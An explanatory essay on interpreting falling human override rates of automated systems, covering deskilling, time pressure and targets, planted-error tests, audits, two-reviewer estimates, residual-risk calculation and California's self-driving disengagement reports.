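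"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. A few months seems a short time for such experienced people to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have picked up a habit of searching less widely. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when an AI was marking them. A habit might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill, but it would affect patients examined without the AI in the same way.

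The consequences for patients are uncertain too. The doctors found nearly the same number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination in both periods, and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out harm. A study of the same question by Okumura and colleagues was more encouraging, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on it, called its findings "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance elsewhere, but it can't show how much skill other operators will lose.

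An override log alone can't show skill loss, because it records only what people do while the system is running. Managers also need to measure how well people work when it is off. If the hospital's coordinators book 400 cases by hand on ten afternoons each quarter, managers can check whether hand-made schedules cause more delays than they did two years ago. They would have to adjust for difficulty, because coordinators may switch the software off on unusually hard days. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, which would preserve the skill and provide a fairer sample of it.

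### Too little time to disagree

An employer can reduce overrides by giving operators less time for each decision, even if their attention, trust and skill stay the same. The hospital's coordinators opened 4,000 assignments in 780 hours, so they had just under 12 minutes for each. If managers halved the hours, coordinators who opened the same number would have less than six. A coordinator could still see that a four-hour operation doesn't fit in a two-hour slot, but she might no longer have time to ring the theatre and ask whether a device is free. In the log, overrides that depend on a phone call would fall first, while those based on what is visible on the screen would continue.

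Having to justify an override has a similar effect, because it raises the amount of suspicion an operator needs before she acts. Suppose again that a needed override saves an hour and a needless one wastes ten minutes. If a coordinator thinks there is a probability *q* that an assignment is wrong, she should change it when

60*q* > 10(1 − *q*),

that is, when *q* is more than about 14%. If every change also requires a form that takes ten minutes, the right-hand side grows by ten and the threshold rises to about 29%. The coordinator would be acting reasonably if she let an assignment stand that she thought had a one in four chance of being wrong. In practice, the form may discourage her more than this, since she has to fill it in herself while somebody else suffers the delay.

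### Rejected rents at RealPage

American landlords use software from RealPage to set the rents of flats. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, claiming that it used confidential data from competing landlords to help them raise rents together. The complaint alleged that the software made it easy to accept recommendations, even automatically, but that staff had to give a business reason for rejecting one. It also alleged that RealPage's pricing advisers could challenge that reason and take a disagreement to the person's superior. RealPage denied breaking the law and maintained that landlords were free to set their own prices.

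In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in which RealPage agreed to limit its use of competitors' confidential data, remove or redesign features that restricted price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, so the claims about rejected recommendations remain allegations.

Whether a rent recommendation is wrong depends on whose interests count. A rent that is too high for tenants or for competition may be what the landlord wants, so even careful staff would have no reason to override it. If the alleged procedure did suppress rejections, the reasons staff gave for rejecting recommendations would become less varied. Staff who have to defend every rejection soon learn which explanations their reviewers accept, so they would give a few standard reasons and stop recording doubts that are hard to document.

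### A target of 1% at naviHealth

Targets can suppress overrides even when operators don't have to explain them. naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, managed care for older Americans after they left hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT, citing internal documents and former employees, reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's predictions and had later tightened the target to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, according to the report. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

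A 1% target leaves very little room for judgement, about four hours on a predicted stay of 17 days. If the target applied to the average over a caseload, one patient could stay longer, but 20 such patients would share a margin of only 3.4 days. An employee who gave three extra days to someone recovering slowly would use almost all of it and might then have to refuse the next patient extra time for reasons unrelated to that patient's health.

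Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in the same month. They alleged that the algorithm had an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed a refusal of care won more than 90% of the time. But by their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals. The other 99,800 refusals could have been mostly right or mostly wrong, since people with strong cases may be much more likely to appeal. The reversal rate is a good reason to check the refusals that nobody challenged, but it is not the algorithm's error rate. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims and allowed others, including breach of contract, to go ahead, though that decision did not establish that the allegations were true.

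A target like this should leave a recognisable pattern. Before it takes effect, actual stays differ from the predictions by widely varying amounts. Afterwards, many will bunch just inside the permitted margin. If managers assess staff every month, overrides may also become rarer towards the end of the month, when staff have used up their allowance, even though patients' needs are unlikely to follow a monthly cycle.

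### Polish clerks who rarely changed a profile

Overrides of one public system in Poland seem to have been rare from the start. In 2014, the government introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on their records and interview answers. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile were eligible for the least. Officially, the clerk could change the result.

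The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, studied the profiling system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. Jędrzej Niklas, one of the report's three authors, later said the likely reasons were lack of time, fear of what supervisors would say, and a belief that the computer was objective. The low rate does not show how much each reason contributed.

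The override rate limits how many errors clerks can have corrected. The catch rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate, because not every override corrects an error. If just 5% of the profiles were wrong and clerks changed 1%, they corrected at most a fifth of the errors. The same calculation works for any system if evidence from outside the log shows that at least a certain share of its decisions are wrong.

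A manager would have learned nothing by waiting for the Polish override rate to fall, because it was already near zero. Comparing offices would have been more useful. If clerks with more time for each interview, or with a more tolerant supervisor, changed several times as many profiles for similar people, working conditions would partly explain the low national rate. The log would still not reveal any clerk who got the profile she wanted by adjusting how she entered the answers.

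Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against parts of the scheme in 2018, holding that its rules on personal data belonged in an act of parliament instead of a ministerial regulation. The government abandoned the system in 2019. The Tribunal did not decide whether the profiles were accurate or whether clerks should have changed more of them.

### Algorithm aversion and justified trust

Some operators intervene too much, and for them a lower override rate is the right goal. The bail judges who overrode a risk score mostly made matters worse, as did the doctors who rejected good advice about heart sounds. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She linked this to the importance of skill to workers, who lose status and interest when they only watch a machine. A log from that plant would have shown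 more overrides on nights without managers, regardless of how good the automation was.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave another cause its name in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or an algorithm's. The algorithm was more accurate on average, but people who had seen it perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen it beat a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more readily than the algorithm's.

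*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and that they made better forecasts as a result. A limited power to override may therefore be useful even when most individual overrides are not, because people who have it are more willing to accept the rest of the output.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight, and were less accurate as a result. These findings are compatible with those of studies that found aversion to algorithms, because participants in those studies had often just watched the algorithm fail. Together, the results suggest that operators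 may trust a new system too much at first, then turn against it after its first visible mistake. Overrides would then rise for reasons that have little to do with the system's average performance.

Operators can also get better at telling the system's errors from choices that only look odd. In the British study of railway signallers, those who intervened least said they understood the software better, although nobody tested whether they did. Suppose the hospital's coordinators used to move operations forward whenever they saw an unexplained 20-minute gap, until an engineer told them the software leaves it for cleaning. If this and similar explanations cut *f* from 2% to 0.5% while *p* and *h* stayed the same, needless overrides would fall from 192 to 48, and the override rate from 4.72% to 3.28%, with no change in missed errors.

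The share of overrides that reviewers judge right would rise from 59% to 85%. That share can also rise when people become reluctant to object, so the absolute numbers are more informative. Coordinators who have learned should still make around 280 right overrides and lose only the needless ones, such as moves to close a gap. If they are afraid to object, or worn down by forms, they should make fewer right overrides too. Better software would also reduce that number, so a fall doesn't prove that coordinators are intimidated. But if the number of right overrides holds steady for several quarters while needless ones disappear, learning is the most likely explanation, unless the software's errors have increased just enough to offset those that coordinators no longer catch.

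## Measuring the errors that operators miss

The hospital's coordinators changed 268 assignments in the later quarter and left 9,732 alone. Of those 9,732, 30 were wrong if the software had improved, or 300 if the coordinators had stopped checking properly. To find out which is closer to the truth, managers can plant errors and count how many the coordinators catch, audit a random sample of the unchanged assignments, or have a second person check the same assignments and compare the results.

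### Planted threats in airport X-rays

A planted error is an output known to be wrong that is mixed in with real ones to test whether operators catch it. It has no real-world effect. Airport security uses planted errors, but Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to an earlier remark, made by Broadbent in 1964, about people who monitored radar or inspected factory goods.

Many airports now use a version called threat image projection (TIP). Software in the X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was planted. A message also appears if the officer doesn't respond to a planted item in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual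 Screener Performance*). European rules require extra training for officers who catch too few planted items.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer whose score on the planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding the real item.

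But officers caught a smaller share of real items (79%) than of planted ones. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer with a TIP score of 90% should not be expected to detect 90% of actual threats. The hospital should likewise treat a catch rate from planted errors as probably too high, and use it mainly to compare one quarter with another.

Comparing individuals reliably takes many tests. At this airport, an officer needed about 100 planted images in half a year before 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences in ability. When a score affects someone's job, that share should be at least 80% and ideally above 90%. Reaching 80% took 159 images in the first half-year and 324 in the last. Reaching 90% took 357 and 728, and no officer saw 728 images in the last half-year. A hospital that plants 40 errors a quarter can therefore assess its coordinators as a group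 but shouldn't use the results to discipline any of them.

The number of images needed rose because the officers' scores rose. Once nearly all officers catch more than 90% of the images, the differences between them are too small to measure well. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, and the researchers recommend replacing the easiest ones when the average score approaches 90%.

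### Realism and recognising the test

Operators may also catch a planted error because it looks fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 TIP images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% had a visible fault or showed an implausible scene. Officers described bombs that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe and guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide one. These problems affected 65% of images with the item added to loose objects in a tray, but 8% of images with it added to a bag.

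The effect on scores was smaller than these figures suggest. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 83 other officers viewed the images. Items that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not detectably easier to find. The researchers calculated that without the odd angles, the share of planted items that officers missed at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. That calculation covers only image faults, so implausible hiding places might add to the bias.

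Operators who know about a test can catch more errors than they usually would. In radiotherapy, doctors meet every week to review one another's treatment plans. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, slipped 20 plans with simulated errors into these meetings, and the doctors detected 55% of them. An editorial on the study, *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* by Chera, Potters and Marks (2020), reports that detection rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the next four, as a growing number of senior doctors learned about the study. Those percentages are consistent with 3 of 9 plans and then 8 of 11, so the rise could be due to chance. If the rise was real, the doctors were probably checking harder because they knew about the test, and the 73% would overstate how well they normally review plans.

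The same editorial reports that doctors detected 75% of the faulty plans in the first half-hour of a meeting but only 25% in the second. If the hospital planted all its errors at the start of a shift, it might miss a similar decline.

### Forty planted errors in the hospital

The hospital first needs a list of realistic errors. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) selected from two databases of real incidents the 17 errors with the highest scores for frequency and severity. Eight physicists then reviewed mock charts containing these errors and detected 67% overall. They noticed a misplaced beam centre in a reconstructed X-ray 93% of the time, but never noticed that a chart used the wrong CT scan.

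The mix of planted errors therefore has to match the mix of real ones, or the hospital has to correct for the difference. Suppose again that three-quarters of the scheduler's errors are easy to see, and that coordinators catch 90% of those but only 10% of the hard ones. If the hospital planted 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, coordinators would catch about 50% of the planted errors, even though they catch 70% of real ones. Weighting the two catch rates by the real mix gives the correct 70% (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%).

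Next, someone who doesn't work on the scheduling desk invents 40 patients with wrong assignments and places them at random across days, shifts and coordinators. A planted error counts as caught only if the coordinator changes or rejects the assignment, because an error that is noticed but still approved would affect a patient the same way as one that is missed. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one radiation therapist pointed out every planted error aloud, then got distracted and approved all the scans.

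Suppose coordinators catch 28 of the 40, or 70%. The Wilson interval, which Gopan and colleagues also used, gives the range of true catch rates that fit this result. If *c* is the share caught, *n* the number planted and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[*c* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 28 of 40 planted errors caught, the interval is about 55% to 82%. If coordinators catch only 10, it is about 14% to 40%. These ranges don't overlap, so 40 planted errors are enough to distinguish between the explanations for the falling override rate.

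Dividing the number of useful overrides by the catch rate gives an estimate of total errors, including those that coordinators missed. If reviewers judge that 100 of the 268 overrides corrected a wrong assignment, and coordinators catch 25% of errors, there were about 100 ÷ 0.25 = 400 errors, of which coordinators missed 300. The interval for the catch rate puts the number missed between about 150 and 600. With 70 useful overrides and a catch rate of 70%, the estimate is 30 missed errors, with a range of about 15 to 58.

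These ranges assume that the 40 tests are independent. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of planted defects in AI code review, reused the same eight cases in repeated trials. Two comparisons had looked statistically significant, but their *p*-values rose from 0.017 and 0.019 to 0.0625 and 0.109 once the analysis allowed for the repetition. The hospital would have the same problem if it made five near-copies of each of eight errors. If the results for copies of the same error had a correlation of 0.5, the 40 tests would provide only about as much information as 13 independent ones. The ranges would widen to 43–88% and 9–52%, which overlap.

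Planting errors can also change how well people look for them. Airports use TIP partly for this reason, and in an early American plan for testing it, Maguire and Dunn asked whether it improved officers' performance. People miss fewer threats when threats are more common, so planting some should help officers find the real ones. In the hospital, 40 planted errors among 10,000 assignments would raise the share of wrong assignments from 4% to 4.4%, or from 1% to 1.4%. That probably has little effect on how well coordinators find errors, but a hospital that planted 400 would be measuring them under conditions it had created.

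### Removing planted errors safely

Talcott and colleagues put most of their simulated errors into palliative cases, to avoid any chance of treating a living patient with a faulty plan. Chera and colleagues accept the reason but point out that doctors may review palliative plans less rigorously, which would make the detection rate lower than it would be for other plans.

At the airport, a planted item exists only on the screen. When an officer catches one, the machine removes it and the officer must check the bag again, because it might also contain a real threat. An officer who sees threats only in tests may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that nothing was planted in it. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests with real items as well.

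A planted error can lead to changes in the real schedule. For example, a coordinator who sees that an invented patient needs a device already in use may move a real patient to make room. The software should therefore reveal the test as soon as she acts, before she changes anything else, and ask her to check the real assignments around it. If she accepts a planted error, the software should remove it before theatre staff receive the list. The hospital can also hold back the list until someone confirms that every planted case is gone. If the hospital can't guarantee that all planted cases will be removed, it should run the test on a copy of the schedule, although coordinators would then know that it was a test.

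### Auditing the assignments that nobody changed

An audit looks for real errors instead of invented ones. The hospital draws 300 assignments at random from the 9,732 that coordinators let stand. An auditor receives the inputs for each case, decides what assignment would have been acceptable, and only then sees what the software chose. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), an opinion piece by the consultant Leigh Coney, recommends a similar review of calls the system was confident about, "as though the system had said nothing". Coney also advises against letting the people who act on a system's output audit it, because the time pressure they work under makes them defer to it. Coney did not test this advice.

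If the software has improved, 30 of the 9,732 accepted assignments are wrong, and the auditor should find about one error in a sample of 300 (0.9 on average). If the coordinators have disengaged, 300 are wrong, and the auditor should find about nine (9.2 on average). The actual counts will vary by chance, but a cut-off of four errors separates the two cases well. The auditor would find four or more errors only about 1.5% of the time if the software has improved, and three or fewer less than 2% of the time if the coordinators have disengaged.

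The audit gives a less precise estimate of the number of missed errors. Nine errors in 300 is 3%, which implies about 290 in all the accepted assignments, with a 95% interval of roughly 150 to 550. The hospital can still use this estimate to fill in the table that it couldn't complete from the override log alone. If reviewers find that 100 overrides corrected an error, adding the estimated 290 missed errors gives about 390 in total, an error rate of 3.9%, of which coordinators caught about 26%.

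The auditor's own mistakes can substantially change the error count. If the auditor wrongly marks just 1% of correct assignments as errors, a sample of 300 gains about three false errors, so a safe quarter would show about four errors instead of one and look suspicious. An auditor who misses 30% of real errors would report about six out of nine. A second auditor should recheck every reported error, which takes little work because there are so few. Finding the errors that the first auditor missed is much harder.

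### When an audit finds nothing

In the safe case, about 40% of audits of 300 assignments would find no errors, though there could still be some among the other 9,432. When an audit finds none, the rule of three gives a simple upper limit on the error rate.

If a share *m* of the accepted assignments is wrong, the chance that *n* random ones are all correct is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

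(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had performed a particular procedure more than 30 times without a disaster.

If an audit of *n* = 300 assignments finds no errors, the upper limit is 1%, or about 97 of the 9,732 accepted assignments. That would be strong evidence against 300 missed errors, but it could not distinguish 30 from 90. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the hospital would need to audit 3,000 assignments and find no errors. Auditing a reasonable number of assignments can rule out widespread inattention, but showing that a very rare error never happens would take more checking than most organisations can manage.

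The rule also requires independent observations. *We Fixed the Scorer First* calculated an upper limit of about 2.1% for an error it had not observed, but does not treat this as a limit on the actual error rate, because the trials repeated the same cases. Similarly, 300 assignments from one surgeon's lists in one week would reveal little about the rest of the hospital.

### Checking more of the high-risk operations

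A simple random sample contains few of the cases where an error could do the most harm. Suppose the quarter included 500 high-risk operations and coordinators accepted the assignments for 450 of them. A random sample of 300 from the 9,732 accepted assignments would include only about 14 of those 450. If the auditor found no errors in those 14, the rule of three would be too crude, and by an exact calculation the error rate could still be up to 19%.

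The hospital can instead audit 150 high-risk assignments and 150 others. Each audited case must then count for the number of cases it represents.

| | Accepted | Audited | Each audited case represents | Errors found | Estimated missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk operations | 450 | 150 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Other operations | 9,282 | 150 | 61.9 | 4 | 248 |
| Total | 9,732 | 300 | | 16 | 284 |

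Without the weights, 16 errors in 300 would suggest about 519 missed errors, almost twice the correct estimate. Riz à Porta and colleagues made this kind of correction in their study of TIP images. Officers at the airport missed about 12% of planted items, but the researchers took 25% of their sample from missed images to get enough difficult ones. They had to give the missed images less weight to describe ordinary TIP images.

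Oversampling makes the overall estimate less precise. One more error found among the 150 ordinary cases would add 62 errors to the hospital's estimated total, compared with 32 in a simple random sample of 300. Oversampling is usually still worthwhile because the hospital learns far more about the operations where errors are most dangerous.

### Comparing two independent reviewers

The third method uses how often the two people found the same errors to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. If half do, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

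A single inspector's count has the same weakness as the override rate, because it depends on both the number of defects and the inspector's ability to detect them. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) explains that a second, independent inspector makes it possible to separate the two.

Suppose a coordinator has handled a batch of 2,000 assignments. A second person checks the original assignments without seeing what the coordinator changed. After removing the false alarms, the hospital finds that the coordinator caught 50 errors and the reviewer 40, and that 25 were the same. The reviewer found half of the coordinator's 50. If he also found half of all the errors, his 40 are half of 80. In general,

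estimated errors = (coordinator's errors × reviewer's errors) ÷ errors both found = 50 × 40 ÷ 25 = 80.

Together, the two people found 50 + 40 − 25 = 65 different errors, so they both missed an estimated 15 of the estimated total of 80. The coordinator's estimated catch rate is 50 of 80, or about 63%. Even if the two people worked independently, the estimated total has a standard error of about 6.5, so the true number could easily be 70 or 90.

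This works only if someone can match the errors on the two lists. When that is impossible, for example because a product has many identical parts that move around, Gadrich and Katriel showed that the number of errors can still be estimated from how the two inspectors' counts vary together from item to item. Their method assumes that defects occur independently and at a steady rate. A hospital that applied it to daily totals would probably underestimate its errors, because bad days would raise both people's counts and make both people look more thorough than they are.

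The ordinary method has a similar weakness. Errors that are easy for one person to see are usually easy for another, so the overlap is larger than it would be by chance. Suppose that 300 of the hospital's original 400 errors are easy to see and 100 are hard, and that the coordinators and the reviewers each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
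|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Coordinators find | 270 | 10 | 280 |
| Reviewers find | 270 | 10 | 280 |
| Both find | 243 | 1 | 244 |
| Neither finds | 3 | 81 | 84 |

The formula applied to the last column gives 280 × 280 ÷ 244, or about 321 errors. Since the two groups found 316 between them, the hospital would conclude that only five remained, when there were 84. Applying the formula to each type separately gives the correct totals of 300 and 100. But the figure for hard errors depends on the one error that both groups found. If both had found two of the same errors, the estimate would be 50, and if they had found none in common, the formula would give no estimate.

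Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size*, regard this kind of dependence as common in real data and propose a statistical model that allows for it. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) explains that the dependence can also run in the other direction. If the reviewer concentrated on cases the coordinator had skipped, the two would find few of the same errors and the estimate would be too high.

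Adding reviewers improves the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum for useful estimates in software inspections, but few hospitals could spare four people to check the same schedule. Choosing a second reviewer with different information is more practical. A theatre nurse who knows where the equipment is kept would probably share fewer blind spots with the coordinators than another coordinator would. If the reviewer is too similar to the coordinator, the hospital should treat the estimate as a minimum.

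### From missed errors to residual risk

All three methods produce counts, but 100 short delays may matter less than one operation that can't go ahead. Other people may also correct an error after the coordinator has missed it. To calculate the residual risk, the hospital multiplies the number of missed errors of each type by the share that nobody corrects in time and by the average harm of those that remain. It then adds the harm from overrides that made things worse:

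residual risk = sum over types of (missed errors × share not corrected × average harm) + harmful overrides × average harm.

Suppose nine out of ten missed errors would delay an operation and the tenth would stop it from going ahead. Theatre staff correct 75% of the delaying errors in time, and the rest delay patients by an average of two hours. Staff also correct half of the errors that would stop an operation, and each one they don't correct adds 11 hours of waiting. A missed error then causes an average delay of one hour, as in the earlier calculation of when overrides are worthwhile. A needless override again wastes ten minutes.

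| | Starting quarter | Better software | Disengaged operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors that would delay an operation | 108 | 27 | 270 |
| Missed errors that would stop an operation | 12 | 3 | 30 |
| Needless overrides | 192 | 198 | 168 |
| Hours lost to delaying errors | 54 | 13.5 | 135 |
| Hours lost to stopping errors | 66 | 16.5 | 165 |
| Hours lost to needless overrides | 32 | 33 | 28 |
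| Residual risk, in hours | 152 | 63 | 328 |

The same fall in the override rate could mean that the residual risk has dropped by more than half or more than doubled. If the software has improved, needless overrides cause just over half of the remaining harm, so the next improvement might be to help coordinators recognise correct assignments. If the coordinators have disengaged, needless overrides are a minor problem.

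A complete calculation would also include overrides that replaced one wrong assignment with another. A death is hard to express in hours of delay. The hospital could choose a very large number, but the total would then depend mostly on that choice. It is clearer to report separately the errors that could kill or permanently injure someone.

Each figure in the calculation is uncertain, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits gives too pessimistic a result. For example, an audit of 300 assignments finds no errors, so the upper limit for missed errors is 1%. None of 30 past missed errors harmed a patient, so the upper limit for the share that cause harm is 10%. Multiplying these limits suggests that up to 0.1% of assignments could cause harm, but both rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once. If the hospital treats all values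 of each rate as equally likely before seeing the data, the 95% upper limit for the product is about 0.04%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that analysts should use all the available information and carry the full range of uncertainty through the calculation. If an earlier audit found one error in 300 and nothing relevant has changed since, the combined record of one in 600 is a better estimate than either zero or 1%. But whether anything has changed is often what the hospital is trying to find out, so it should also show the result without the earlier data.

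### A Bayesian framework for automation risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a similar calculation for AI systems in general:

expected loss = P(*F*) × P(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*].

P(*F*) is the probability that the system fails, P(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation *A*, and E[*S* | *H*] is the average severity of that harm. In their example, a lender's AI handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures cause harm, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of them, it is $225,000. Two companies with equally accurate software can therefore face very different risks.

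The hospital's figures can test several of the framework's assumptions. One is that harm occurs only when a failure takes effect, so overriding a correct decision never causes harm. That assumption would leave out 33 of the 63 hours in the better-software case. It would also make closer human oversight look harmless apart from its cost, but oversight by most of the bail judges did harm.

Srivastava and Sah also show that the probability of harm equals the probability that a failed output takes effect, but only if every such output causes harm. In the hospital, theatre staff correct many errors after the coordinator has missed them. Ignoring these corrections would raise the estimated harm from missed errors in the disengaged case from 300 hours to 870. An analyst could avoid this overestimate by including the harmless cases in the average severity, but could then no longer see how much harm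 the theatre staff prevent.

They also assume that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation, and conclude that an organisation can reduce failures and improve oversight independently. They acknowledge that the assumption may be false, since a high level of automation may have discouraged testing in one of their examples. The research on rare targets suggests another difficulty, since people may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. In the earlier example, that decline left 60 missed errors a quarter, where the framework would predict 30.

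Srivastava and Sah's main case study shows how easily the formula can produce false precision. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They set this loss equal to P(*F*) × 0.9 × $500 million and infer that the release had about a 98% chance of failing. But the formula gives an average over many releases, and $440 million was the loss from one that had already failed. A release with a 1% chance of failing could have cost just as much if it failed. They also use 0.9, their rating of how automated the system was, as if it were the probability of harm. They leave empirical testing of the framework to future work.

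### Errors that auditors cannot recognise

None of these methods finds an error that everyone involved would miss. In the hazard tests of the radiotherapy planning tool, the physicists who approved the final outlines of the treatment area all missed the same error, a set of missing CT slices, which the researchers knew about only because they had planted it. If the slices had been missing from a real scan, those physicists would have found no error in an audit, and comparing their findings would not have suggested that any remained.

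Better-qualified reviewers and better tools can reduce the number of missed errors. *Development and validation of a checklist* tested reviewers on automatically generated radiotherapy plans containing planted errors. In one type of error, the treatment of the target area did not match the prescription. Half of the physicists and none of the less experienced residents noticed this without a checklist. With a checklist, all of the physicists and 17% of the residents noticed it. However, checklists and planted errors can only cover problems that somebody has already thought of.

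All three methods could miss the hospital's shared device. If the equipment list wrongly records two devices, an auditor using that list will approve both bookings. A second reviewer with the same list will agree, and nobody will plant a clash that they don't know is possible. The first sign may be a surgeon waiting for equipment that is in use next door. The hospital also needs to investigate delays, cancellations and injuries without assuming that the schedule was right, and to ask theatre staff what they had to fix on the day. Once it traces a delay to the shared device, the hospital can correct the equipment list, look for the same fault in past schedules and add it to the next set of planted errors.

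## How California replaced disengagement counts for self-driving cars

Unlike the hospital, which can plant errors in its own schedule and audit its own assignments, a government that regulates other people's systems depends mostly on what the makers report. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report how often the cars stopped driving themselves because something had gone wrong. The counts in these disengagement reports became the best-known public statistic on human override. In April 2026 the state replaced the reports with several other measures.

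### What counted as a disengagement

California's first testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Testing Rules* (2014). The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology detected a failure, or when safety required the test driver to take control. The definition therefore covered both human overrides, such as a driver grabbing the wheel because the car is drifting towards a kerb, and events that were not overrides, such as the software finding a broken sensor and handing over control.

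Every year, companies with testing permits reported their miles, their disengagements and the circumstances of each disengagement. The last reports covered December 2024 to November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The department said the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

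The reports left out tests in simulation, on private roads and in other states. They also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a company to offer its cars to the public. This was a large omission. Waymo, which runs the state's main robotaxi service, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That averages more than 22 million miles a year, more than twice the test mileage of all companies combined in the last reporting year. A bill in the California Legislature would have extended disengagement reports to deployed cars from July 2025, but it did not become law.

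### Why miles per disengagement can rise

Readers of the reports usually divided miles by disengagements and took a higher figure as a sign of greater safety. This ratio is the inverse of the override rate per mile, so it depends on the same three unknowns as the hospital's rate.

The reported number of disengagements also depends on what the company counts as one. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old rules as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. But the legal definition covered a driver's takeover only when safety required it. A company that followed the definition strictly could report far fewer disengagements than one that reported every takeover.

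Google's first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, shows how much the disengagement rate depended on which events a company reported. Google wrote that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. It decided which of its drivers' takeovers to report by replaying them in a simulator to see what the car would have done. If Google had reported ten times as many disengagements, the rate for the same cars would have been one every 124 miles.

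The next table uses an invented company to show other ways to change the figure without changing the software. The company's drivers take over once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on motorways.

| | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the miles in the city | 100,000 | 55 | 1,818 |
| One-tenth of the miles in the city | 100,000 | 19 | 5,263 |
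| Half in the city, but drivers wait longer before taking over | 100,000 | 22 | 4,545 |
| Half in the city, plus 100,000 driverless miles with 5 deactivations | 200,000 | 60 | 3,333 |

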